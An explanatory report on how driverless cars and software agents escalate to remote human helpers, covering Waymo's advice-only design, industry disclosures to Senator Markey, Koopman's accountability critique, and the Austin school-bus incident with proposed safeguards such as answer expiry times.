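# How a stuck AI agent should coordinate with remote human help

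## Getting stuck and asking a remote person for help

Robotaxis, delivery robots, drones and software agents (programs built on a language model that operate websites, files and other programs) carry out tasks with no person present. All of them encounter situations they cannot handle. Many can then contact a remote person, who looks at the problem through cameras or on a screen and sends back an answer, a plan or, in some systems, steering commands. In this report, the agent is the automated system doing the task, the helper is the remote person, and an escalation is when the agent passes a question or decision to the helper.

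An AI agent can get stuck without breaking down. For example, a driverless car is on a two-lane street where a road crew has closed its lane with cones and a parked lorry, and the only way past is to cross a solid line into the oncoming lane. The car stops, switches on its hazard lights and sends its camera views to a helper while a bus waits behind it. In another case, a software agent is replacing a company's insurance policy. It has filled in most of the form when the insurer's website shows a login page that requires a code from an employee's phone. The agent has no access to the phone, so it stops and sends the employee a message.

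### What counts as stuck

An agent is stuck when it reaches a point in its task that it cannot get past by itself, which can happen in three ways. First, it may be unable to proceed at all, because traffic cones leave no path that a car's planning software accepts or because a code it needs is on someone else's phone. Second, it may see several possible actions and have no good reason to choose one over the others, as when a dark shape on the road could be a bag or a rock, or a customer list holds two people called J. Martin. Third, it may have a workable action but lack permission to take it, such as making a payment above the program's spending limit or driving across a solid line. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) gives crossing a solid line as an example of how remote help can briefly extend a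 vehicle's normal operating limits, provided the helper watches while it happens.

Almost any competent person with a clear view can give an uncertain agent the information it needs. If the agent lacks permission, it needs someone with the authority to grant it, however well it understands the scene. Better sensors and models should make agents uncertain less often, but agents will still need permission wherever somebody has decided that a person should make the choice. The car at the roadworks has both problems, because it must find out whether the oncoming lane is clear for long enough and whether it is allowed to drive there.

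An agent can't ask for help with a fault it hasn't noticed. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one keeps driving, and a program that picks the wrong J. Martin sends the letter. Someone watching from outside has to catch such faults. In the control room that Wolf and colleagues describe, a fleet manager oversees many vehicles and may notice odd behaviour or conflicting readings in one that has reported no trouble. The manager then asks a remote operator to connect to it. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, call help that begins this way proactive, and help that the vehicle requests reactive. Proactive help depends on someone looking in the right place, and Wolf and colleagues are unsure whether a person watching a whole fleet understands any one vehicle well enough to step in.

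### Three levels of help

| Level of help | Driverless car | Software agent | Who carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to a question | "That object is an empty bag" | "The customer is the J. Martin in Leeds" | Agent |
| Advice or a plan | A new path around the roadworks | "Leave the form and use the renewal page" | Agent |
| Direct control | The helper steers and brakes | The helper takes over the browser and logs in | Helper |

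SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standards body's standard vocabulary for road vehicles, separates only the bottom row of this table from the rest. It defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle in response to a particular event, so that the trip can continue when the vehicle meets something it cannot manage. The vehicle still performs the whole "dynamic driving task", which means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to it, but not choosing where to go. The bag and the new path in the table are SAE International's own examples, and both end with the vehicle driving itself. Waymo's robotaxis request this kind of help.

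In remote driving, a remote person performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time. The remote driver watches the road, responds to it and has the authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed.

A vehicle's automation level can depend on whether a remote person drives it or only instructs it. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a passing manoeuvre. A vehicle that needs a remote person to drive it through the manoeuvre is Level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, while one that receives instructions and makes the manoeuvre on its own is Level 4. Because the level is based on whether the vehicle needs the driver, a Level 4 car may still allow a remote person to drive it, as long as it can bring itself to a safe stop without one.

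Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the helper's input enters the vehicle's software, and they argue that it is a mistake to go by the helper's equipment, such as a mouse or a steering wheel. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and a speed, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. In their account, input that the vehicle processes at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, and input that goes directly to the acting stage is driving. Suppose the car has stopped for a shadow that it has classified as an obstacle. A helper with a full set of controls could use them as if to drive over the shadow, and this would still be assistance if the car treated the input only as information about the shadow and planned its own movement. An assistant's input reaches the vehicle before the plan is final, so the vehicle can still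 check it, plan again or override it. A remote driver's commands bypass the vehicle's planning, although separate safety functions may still limit them.

The test works reasonably well for software too. An instruction the employee types to the program goes through the program's own planning, while a click the employee makes in the browser goes straight to the website.

Some interventions fit none of the three levels. A helper may order a vehicle to stop, release it to start again or switch its automation off, without advising or driving it. Wolf and colleagues call this remote intervention. Unfortunately, proposed United Nations guidance uses the same phrase for support during which the automated system still performs the entire driving task (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The British standards body BSI (2023) is stricter than SAE International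 on one point and excludes "immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. That seems sensible, because a person answering questions over a network is badly placed to prevent a collision one second away.

### Continue, wait, resume or yield control

A stuck agent has four choices: continue on its own judgement, wait, resume after a wait, or yield control to the helper.

Continuing is harmless if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, the car may end up in wet concrete or the money in a stranger's account. Escalating every doubt would not work either, because remote help is limited and has its own hazards. *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (Solum, 2026) presents an essay on remote helpers by Matthew Wansley, a law professor, who lists several of these hazards: the link may lag or drop out, a surge of requests may overwhelm the system, and the helper may be tired or misread the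 vehicle's situation. A needless question from one car also makes another car with a serious question wait longer.

The harm from waiting depends mostly on where the agent has stopped, and physical machines differ sharply from software here because a stopped car still occupies the road. SAE International uses the term minimal risk condition for a "stable, stopped condition" that the vehicle or a person brings about to make a crash less likely when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach this condition by itself, and it may pull out of traffic or stop in its current path, depending on what has failed and on the surroundings. The proposed UN guidance is similarly broad. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it says the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, which could be in the traffic lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot.

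So a "minimal" risk condition may be less safe than the name suggests. The UN text calls it a "mitigated" risk condition instead. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting rules in that text, points out that they require no report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and that they do not define "unsafe place". A car that stops across the exit of a fire station could satisfy the definition of the condition. The United Nations (2026) received the text, a draft regulation on automated driving, on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within a six-month period.

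California has a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for the stop that blocks traffic. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, defines it as a stop in an active travel lane from which a driverless vehicle cannot carry on, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the person may drive it at the scene or remotely. The state has since adopted the rules, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Somewhat oddly, under the draft wording, the car at the roadworks has been immobilized if a helper has to drive it out, but not if a helper's advice gets it moving again, however long the bus had to wait.

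A paused program doesn't physically block anyone, and it can often save its position and resume the task hours later. The pause is usually harmless unless it leaves work half done. If the insurance agent cancelled the old policy before it reached the login page, the company has no cover until somebody supplies the code. Programmers can reduce this risk by having the agent buy the new policy before cancelling the old one. A car has less control over where it gets stuck, and a drone in the air has less still, since even hovering drains its battery.

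Resuming is safe only if the helper's answer was right and still holds. The helper at the roadworks may see an empty oncoming lane and approve the crossing, and a cyclist may enter that lane before the approval arrives. Such an answer is stale, meaning that it was correct when the helper gave it but is wrong by the time the agent acts. The remedy is for the agent to check the answer against what it observes just before it moves. But this check can conflict with the purpose of asking, because a car that trusts its sensors completely will never drive over the bag. Trusting the helper completely would leave the car with no defence against the helper's mistakes. Shi and colleagues note that when a helper declares an area drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had detected there, which can weaken its own ability to avoid a collision. They therefore want the helper to keep watching whenever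 advice takes a vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for.

In the design by Wolf and colleagues, a remote operator must approve before a vehicle in a minimal risk condition sets off again. The operator approves once the vehicle can follow its route and the reason for the stop has gone. If the route remains impassable, the operator tries another manoeuvre, either by advising the vehicle or by driving it remotely. If this fails, perhaps because the network is poor, the vehicle stays where it is. If nothing works, the remote operator switches the automation off and a field operator travels to the vehicle.

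Yielding control solves problems that advice cannot, but it requires a handover, the passing of control from agent to helper or back. The helper has to understand the scene from video, vehicle data and maps, without having driven the approach or feeling the car move. The link also has to keep working throughout, because a break would interrupt the driving. Shi and colleagues describe a remote person driving only for a limited time or a particular stretch, then returning the task to the vehicle. This involves two handovers, and the helper and the vehicle need to agree on who is in control at each one.

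### When agent and helper act at once

If they do not agree, they can cause a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which party acts first. For example, suppose two restaurant staff, Anna and Ben, open the same booking for four people at seven o'clock on separate computers. Anna changes the number of guests to six. Ben, whose screen still shows four, changes the time to eight. Each computer saves the whole record, so the booking ends up as four people at eight if Anna saves first, or six at seven if Ben does. Both changes were correct, but neither order produces the right booking of six people at eight, and neither Anna nor Ben sees an error message.

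With a car, a remote helper who believes the handover is complete may steer left around the lorry while the driving software, still in control, starts to move right. It is just as possible that each side leaves the driving to the other. In SAE International's vocabulary, a remote driver can overrule the automated system, while a remote assistant does not drive at all. The vocabulary treats these as separate roles, one of which may follow the other during a trip. A rule about who prevails does not help, however, if the helper and the software disagree about which role the helper has at that moment.

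Software agents can have the same problem without any handover. Suppose the employee gets tired of the insurance form, logs in and buys the policy by hand. The employee then notices the program's message and sends the code it requested. The program resumes where it stopped and buys the policy again.

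## How Waymo cars ask for advice and keep control

The surest way to stop an agent and a helper from steering at the same time is to let only one of them steer. In Waymo's robotaxis, a remote helper may send advice, but the car's own software does all the driving. Waymo outlined this arrangement in 2024 and described it more fully in a February 2026 letter signed by Ryan McNamara, its head of operations. The letter replied to questions about remote helpers that US Senator Edward Markey had sent to seven companies that run automated vehicles.

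### From request to answer

Every request starts in the car. The software contacts a remote helper when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, and it may ask for what amounts to a second opinion even when it could confidently continue on its own. Unlike the fleet manager in the control room that Wolf and colleagues describe, Waymo's helpers do not watch vehicles for signs of trouble, so no helper is looking for mistakes that the software misses.

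Waymo's system matches the request with an available helper certified for that kind of task. Tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether anyone is still in the cabin or whether it needs cleaning, to complex ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

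Waymo's letter does not describe the helper's screen, though the cabin checks imply that the helper has some view of the inside of the car. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter that its helpers can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and see what the software plans to do next. A helper who can see the plan can object to it before the car moves, which is hard to do from video alone.

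Helpers answer within seconds, and the car can keep driving while it waits. Its software keeps working on the problem using sensor data, and Waymo says the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before a helper has answered. If so, asking early has little downside for the car, although it may use up helpers' time.

The software checks a helper's advice against the road before acting on it. Waymo's letter gives an example from a video in the 2024 outline. A helper had suggested a route, but the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the helper proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. Waymo says it confirms with every software release that the car refuses unsafe paths, but its letter includes no results from those tests.

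The advice-only rule has one exception. Suppose a car has stopped on a high-speed road, partly on the shoulder and partly in a lane. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February that it had used this tool only in training.

Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, whether the tool counts as remote driving depends on whether the prompt goes through the car's own planning or straight to its wheels. Waymo's letter does not make this clear. The tool is also useful in few places at present. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, and the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

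### Seventy helpers and three thousand cars

In *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement issued with the letter, Waymo said about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the helpers work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. These figures are from February. Waymo served six US cities then and 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

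Waymo has about 43 cars for each helper on duty, a ratio compatible with very different rates of asking for help. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that a helper was on duty. The fleet would get an answer every 340 miles if each helper answered one request an hour, or about every six miles if each answered one a minute. Both rates are possible with 70 helpers, since an exchange typically lasts only seconds and nobody outside Waymo knows how much of a shift helpers spend waiting.

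Requests must also outnumber answers, perhaps by a lot, because the software resolves most of them before a helper answers. If it resolved nine in ten, the cars would ask ten times as often as helpers answered. Some of the 70 belong to the Event Response Team, whose work includes collisions and towing.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help and what share of those sessions changes the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to disclose how often helpers intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging the software, and that requests per mile have fallen substantially over time.

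Waymo's objection to the raw number of requests is reasonable. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that counting requests can harm safety if it pressures engineers to reduce them, because a car that asks for help less often may be taking more risks. Koopman, an engineer, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years and is otherwise one of the industry's sharper critics on this subject. The objection applies much less to the second half of Markey's question. The share of sessions in which a person's answer changed what the car did would show how much the driving depends on helpers, and a company could publish it without pressuring engineers to reduce requests.

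Motional, a robotaxi company that uses the same advice-only approach, has given one figure of this general kind. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles; by early 2026, about 6% did. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares show that the mix of problems changed, but not whether the cars ask for help less often.

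It is hard to say how many helpers are enough without knowing how often vehicles ask for help. An early version of SB 1246, a California bill on autonomous vehicles, would have set a minimum ratio of helpers to vehicles. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) records that this ratio changed from one helper for every three vehicles to one for every five. Even the looser ratio would require 600 helpers for a fleet of 3,000. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that such a ratio has no connection to how often vehicles ask for help. The objection is correct, but the people who could supply a better number have declined to do so.

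Average demand may also be a poor guide to staffing. Koopman argues that companies need a way to add helpers quickly when an earthquake or power cut stops many cars at once, as a blackout in San Francisco did to Waymo's fleet in December 2025. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and can call in more, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking robotaxis out of service reduces new requests but doesn't help cars that are already stuck.

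### How much the network delay matters

Waymo says the median one-way delay between car and helper is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's office treats the longer overseas delay as a reason to keep helpers in the US. It also cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

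For advice, the time a person takes to look and answer probably matters much more than network delay. Using an overseas centre adds 100 milliseconds in each direction, during which a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second travels one metre in total. If the helper takes five seconds to study the scene and choose an answer, the cyclist travels 25 metres. Moving every helper to Arizona would remove only the added network delay, so the car has to recheck the path however fast the network is.

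But half of all messages take longer than these medians, and Waymo gave no worst-case figure. The table shows the delays that companies disclosed, some in follow-up answers to Markey's office, and what happens when the link fails, according to their letters.

| Company | One-way delay | If the link fails or no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (abroad), median | The car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
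| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | The robotaxi can reach a minimal risk condition alone, for example by pulling over |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Nuro | 200 ms | The vehicle automatically comes to a safe state |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Not described |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | The car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |

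Markey's office notes that these plans have a weakness because they assume the vehicle can reach a safe stop without advice. It usually can, but a car that asked for help because cones had boxed it in may be unable to reach the kerb, so it would stay in the lane if the link failed.

### Five other advice-only designs

Zoox, Aurora, Nuro, May Mobility and Motional all told Markey that their helpers cannot drive the vehicle. Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets helpers take direct control, at low speed and as a last resort. The other companies' designs are broadly similar, but they differ in who proposes the plan and how explicitly they handle old advice.

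Aurora runs driverless trucks. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's helpers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, for instance about an unusual road closure. The truck acts on a suggestion only when its software can find a safe way to do so. Aurora also requires the truck to stay safe if the helper never replies. Nuro says that its helpers give limited, structured input and that its software overrides any input that could create a safety risk.

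At May Mobility, the vehicle often asks the helper for permission. It proposes a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and the helper approves it or suggests something else. The software must then validate the choice, and may reject, adjust or delay it. In a passage of its letter about cybersecurity, May Mobility also says that the system blocks expired commands, but it does not say how long a command lasts. An expiry time is a useful second defence against stale answers because it works even when the car's sensors have missed the change that made the answer wrong.

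Motional gives the clearest account of the order of events. When one of its cars meets strange traffic controls at a pickup area, it stops and sends the helper a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The helper approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row around a blocked area. The software then checks the surroundings again "at the moment of execution", and if an object is in its path, the car stays put whatever the helper advised. If advice can't solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

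The timing of that last check matters because the path could change while the car waits for a gap in traffic, so checking it only when the advice arrived would not be enough. Zoox makes a similar promise about stale information, saying that its robotaxi will not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality". That promise may be hard to keep, because the car asks for help when its sensors have left it unsure.

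### Whether the advisers are drivers

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that all remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably be called driving. In his main example, from San Francisco in January 2024, a helper made what would be a driver's mistake in an ordinary car and told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, and a moped rider who was crossing lost control and fell, presumably reacting to the car. The moped did not hit the car, and no injuries were reported.

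In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman develops the argument with an imaginary trolley on a fixed route, where the only decisions are when to stop and when to go. At first, an operator on board works the pedals. The company moves the operator to a remote centre with a video feed, then replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next it adds software that handles most traffic lights while the operator supervises. The software improves, and eventually the operator connects only when the software cannot determine whether a light is red or green. Engineers then route the button presses through a machine-learning system that has learned to move the trolley whenever the operator presses "go". Finally, without any technical change, the company renames the operator a "remote assistant" and announces that the trolley drives itself.

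Koopman asks at what point the operator stopped being a driver, and the only one he finds is when the company decided to change the job title.

One possible reply is that an operator who connects for a few seconds to answer a question is not supervising the car and cannot prevent a collision that develops after the answer, so it would be unreasonable to hold that person responsible for everything the car does. Another reply is that Koopman's trolley is practically certain to move when the operator presses "go", while a Waymo can reject the instruction. Waymo relies heavily on this second reply. In its letter, it describes helpers' suggestions as advice that the car may use or reject, and says the car can reject anything it assesses as unsafe.

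The car's power to refuse advice protects much better against mistakes that its own sensors can detect. If a helper draws a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the car asks about the colour of a traffic light because its cameras can't determine it, it has little evidence to contradict the answer, so the helper more or less decides whether the car goes. Markey's office makes a related criticism of the companies' assurances, citing a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin after a helper's wrong answer.

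Waymo first answered the charge at a Senate hearing in early February 2026, where it said that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task and that helpers provide guidance. Koopman replied the next day in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it, and asked whether Waymo had ever denied in writing that its helpers are drivers. About two weeks later, Waymo wrote in the letter to Markey that it does not use remote drivers and that helpers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". It added that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited the programme in 2025, examined whether the helpers' work met the definition of remote assistance, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guidance.

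That denial is fairly plain, but it did not satisfy Koopman. He objects that it depends mostly on the word "directly", since a button press can be just as decisive when it passes through software on its way to the motors. The audit does not persuade him either, because he disputes the guidance behind it. He thinks the guidance encourages the notion that helpers have no role in safety, and *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* rejects any such notion.

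Waymo has the better case on engineering terminology. SAE International counts information about an object on the road as assistance, and information about a traffic light seems no different. Koopman replies that SAE's definitions were never meant to determine who is accountable for a crash, and he seems to be right about that.

Koopman is concerned about what happens to an injured person. Negligence law applies to people, who owe others on the road reasonable care, and an employer can also face a claim over an employee's mistake. If no person was driving, the victim must show that the product was defective, which Koopman says is more expensive and harder to win. He notes that he is not a lawyer, but an interview in Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* gives a similar account: once a statute names a remote person as the operator, courts can apply familiar rules to that person and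 the company, and the victim can still bring a claim over the product.

Koopman has suggested that a Waymo should count as a Level 2 vehicle, one that a person must supervise, for the few tens of seconds when it is asking for help. This would make somebody accountable, but Waymo's helpers answer one question and can't supervise the driving. His later proposal, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, is more convincing. It replaces the choice between "driver" and "assistant" with six roles, including supervisor, decision-maker and responder, each of which can affect safety. A helper who reports that a light is green would then be responsible for reading the light carefully, but not for braking.

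Whether remote helpers are called drivers or assistants already has legal consequences in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and from July 2028 it will require companies' remote drivers to be in the United States and hold US licences, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The May draft also applied a similar rule to remote assistants, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The summary of the passed bill in the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* mentions only remote drivers. The June draft defined remote assistance separately from remote driving, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). If the final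 law keeps that distinction, Waymo's helpers in the Philippines can continue advising cars in San Francisco, as long as they don't count as drivers.

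## The wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car sent a remote helper a question about whether the bus's signals were on, received the wrong answer and drove past while pupils were boarding. There was no crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described these events in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

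### The sequence on East Oltorf Street

East Oltorf Street has two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit, and nothing divides the two sides. At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, the bus was heading west and had stopped in the right-hand lane. Its red lights were strobing and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and to remain stopped. The NTSB gives the events in this order:

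1. The Waymo, heading east in the left through lane, stops for the bus. It is the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars pass the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sends a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passes the bus, this time in the right eastbound lane.
5. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
6. The Waymo drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the car behind it follows.

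Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and only the Waymo had asked about it first. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the other cars passing the bus prompted the question. That is plausible, since other drivers ignoring a bus is weak evidence that its signals are off, but the NTSB says only that the Waymo asked after it had stopped.

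### A mistaken helper, old images or a trusting car

The NTSB does not say what the helper saw or how long the reply took, which leaves three explanations open.

The helper may have looked at clear, current images and misread them. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents this as settled in its headline, although the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Even a careful helper could make this mistake. A strobing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still image can show an active light as off. The first three cars also drove between the Waymo and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms.

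The second possibility is that the helper correctly described an older scene. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so "No" was wrong when the car acted on it, and almost certainly wrong when the helper sent it. The answer could have been right only about images from before the bus switched its signals on. The car had already stopped for the bus when it asked, so those images would have been old before the helper received the question. This explanation seems less likely, but a frozen or badly delayed picture could have caused the wrong answer.

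The third explanation is that the car gave the answer too much weight. This could be true alongside either of the others, because a wrong answer could do no harm until the car accepted it. The car had stopped by itself, which suggests that its software had some evidence of a bus it should stop for. Waymo says it logs every exchange between a helper and a car, so its records should show how strong that evidence was and whether "No" outweighed it or replaced it.

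Markey's office asks whether the helper held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The helper was in Michigan, while Waymo's practice of accepting foreign licences concerns its staff in the Philippines. The usual delay to Waymo's US centres is a fraction of a second.

### Passing buses without a helper's advice

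Waymo's cars had also passed school buses for a reason apparently unrelated to helpers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car in Atlanta had stopped for a bus and then driven around it, close to children getting off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to an August 2025 software release. The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and said it had updated all of them by 17 November.

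The car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus eight weeks after the fix. The NTSB later added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymos in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, and that it has yet to determine their causes. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

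Nobody outside the company and the investigations knows how many of these cars had requested a helper's input first. Markey asked Waymo for a list of incidents to which helpers had contributed, but Waymo declined, calling the information confidential. The NTSB's final report may give the number for Austin. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026 and cautioned against guessing at the cause before then.

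### Why the car did not reject the answer

Markey's office is right that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances about dangerous advice, though more on some than on others.

The helper in Austin answered a question of fact rather than suggesting a path, so Waymo's promise to refuse unsafe paths did not apply. The answer determined which traffic rule the software applied. If the bus had no active signals, driving past it was an ordinary manoeuvre, and the car could go once it had checked for obstacles and found none. A final check for objects in the way, like the one Motional describes, would also have let the car through if the lane was empty.

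The stop signals protect a child who is not yet in the lane. Waymo drew a similar distinction in its recall report, which said that passing a stopped bus may carry more risk than staying put, even though the car's sensors can still detect and avoid people as it passes. So the case shows that a false statement about the scene can get past whatever checks the car made and lead to a manoeuvre that the car would have had to rule out given correct information. It does not show that a Waymo would drive into somebody on a helper's advice.

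Checking whether the scene has changed since the helper looked does little good if the helper was wrong from the start and nothing has changed. Zoox's promise is broader because it covers any guidance that conflicts with reality. One Waymo incident can't show whether Zoox keeps that promise, but a fair test could be based on it. The test would give the car a false fact about a signal, with a clear road ahead, and check whether it moves.

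### Giving each answer an age limit

The car could at least have a way to tell how old an answer is. The timeline below shows where the time might go in an exchange like the one in Austin. The network delays are Waymo's median for its US centres, and the other durations are illustrative assumptions.

| Time since the images | Event | Time this step takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The car captures images and sends its question | – |
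| 0.15 s | The question reaches the helper's centre | 0.15 s (Waymo's median) |
| 1.15 s | The system assigns a helper and opens the request | 1 s (assumed) |
| 3.15 s | The helper has read the question and found the bus | 2 s (assumed) |
| 5.15 s | The helper decides and clicks | 2 s (assumed) |
| 5.30 s | The answer reaches the car | 0.15 s (Waymo's median) |
| 5.80 s | The car finishes its checks and starts to move | 0.5 s (assumed) |

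The helper's reading and thinking take 4 of the 5.8 seconds and the network takes 0.3, so even with no network delay, the car would act on information 5.5 seconds old. With live video, the helper could look at the bus again half a second before clicking, and the car would act on information 1.3 seconds old: 0.15 seconds for the picture to arrive, 0.5 for the helper to click, 0.15 for the answer to reach the car and 0.5 for the car's checks.

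The car needs every answer to include the time of the images the helper relied on, and preferably the images themselves. The time of the click is not enough, because an answer sent a moment ago can describe a picture from ten seconds ago. A frozen screen could have misled the helper in Austin this way. The answer should also identify the object it concerns, so that the car cannot apply a "No" about one bus to another bus further up the street. After an incident, the attached images would also show whether the helper misread a clear view or correctly described an old one.

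The answer then expires a set time after the images were taken. With a limit of three seconds, the car would discard the 5.8-second answer above and accept the one based on live video. The limit has to reflect how quickly the fact in question can change. A fallen tree will probably still be there in ten minutes, but a bus can switch on its signals at any moment. If the limit is too short, the car will keep asking and discarding the replies, so after a second expiry it should probably stay where it is and treat the question as unanswered.

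An expiry time doesn't catch an answer that was wrong from the start. To catch one, the car has to recheck the fact it asked about, as well as its path, just before moving. In Austin, it would look again for red lights and stop arms and compare what it found with the helper's "No". If they disagree, the car stays put and asks again with new images. If the second look leaves the car as unsure as before, it has to decide how much to trust the helper.

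### More evidence to go than to stay

The wrong "No" sent the Waymo past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting until the bus left. Because a wrong "No" can do so much more harm, the car should need stronger evidence before accepting an answer that permits a riskier action than its own reading of the scene does.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind one without them. If *p* is the probability that the signals are active, passing is worthwhile only when

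100 × *p* < 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be below about 1%. Suppose also that helpers give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whether the signals are on or off.

If a car's own sensors put the probability at 90%, a helper would wrongly say "No" in 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of such cases and rightly say it in 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8%. After a "No", the probability would therefore still be 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.8), or about 16%, and the car should stay where it is. Even for a car that started at 50%, a "No" would leave the probability at 2%, which is still too high. A second "No" from another helper would lower the first car's probability to about 0.4%, and it could go.

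If a car initially estimates a 0.5% probability that the signals are on, a single "Yes" from a helper raises it to about 20%, so the car should stop. Clearing a car to proceed when its initial estimate is uncertain takes two helpers.

The second helper adds this much only if the two make their mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same picture of a strobe between flashes will probably both say it is off, so the second one needs new images. The rule also has to require stronger evidence for whichever action is riskier, even when that action is staying still. For a car stopped on a railway crossing, an answer telling it to stay should need stronger evidence than one telling it to move.

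### What a "No" can mean

The question in Austin combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or only that the helper saw a school bus but no lit signals. "Active signals" is also vague, since a bus has indicators and hazard lights as well as the red lights and stop arms that require traffic to stop. The car's decision depended on the red lights and stop arms, but neither was mentioned in the question.

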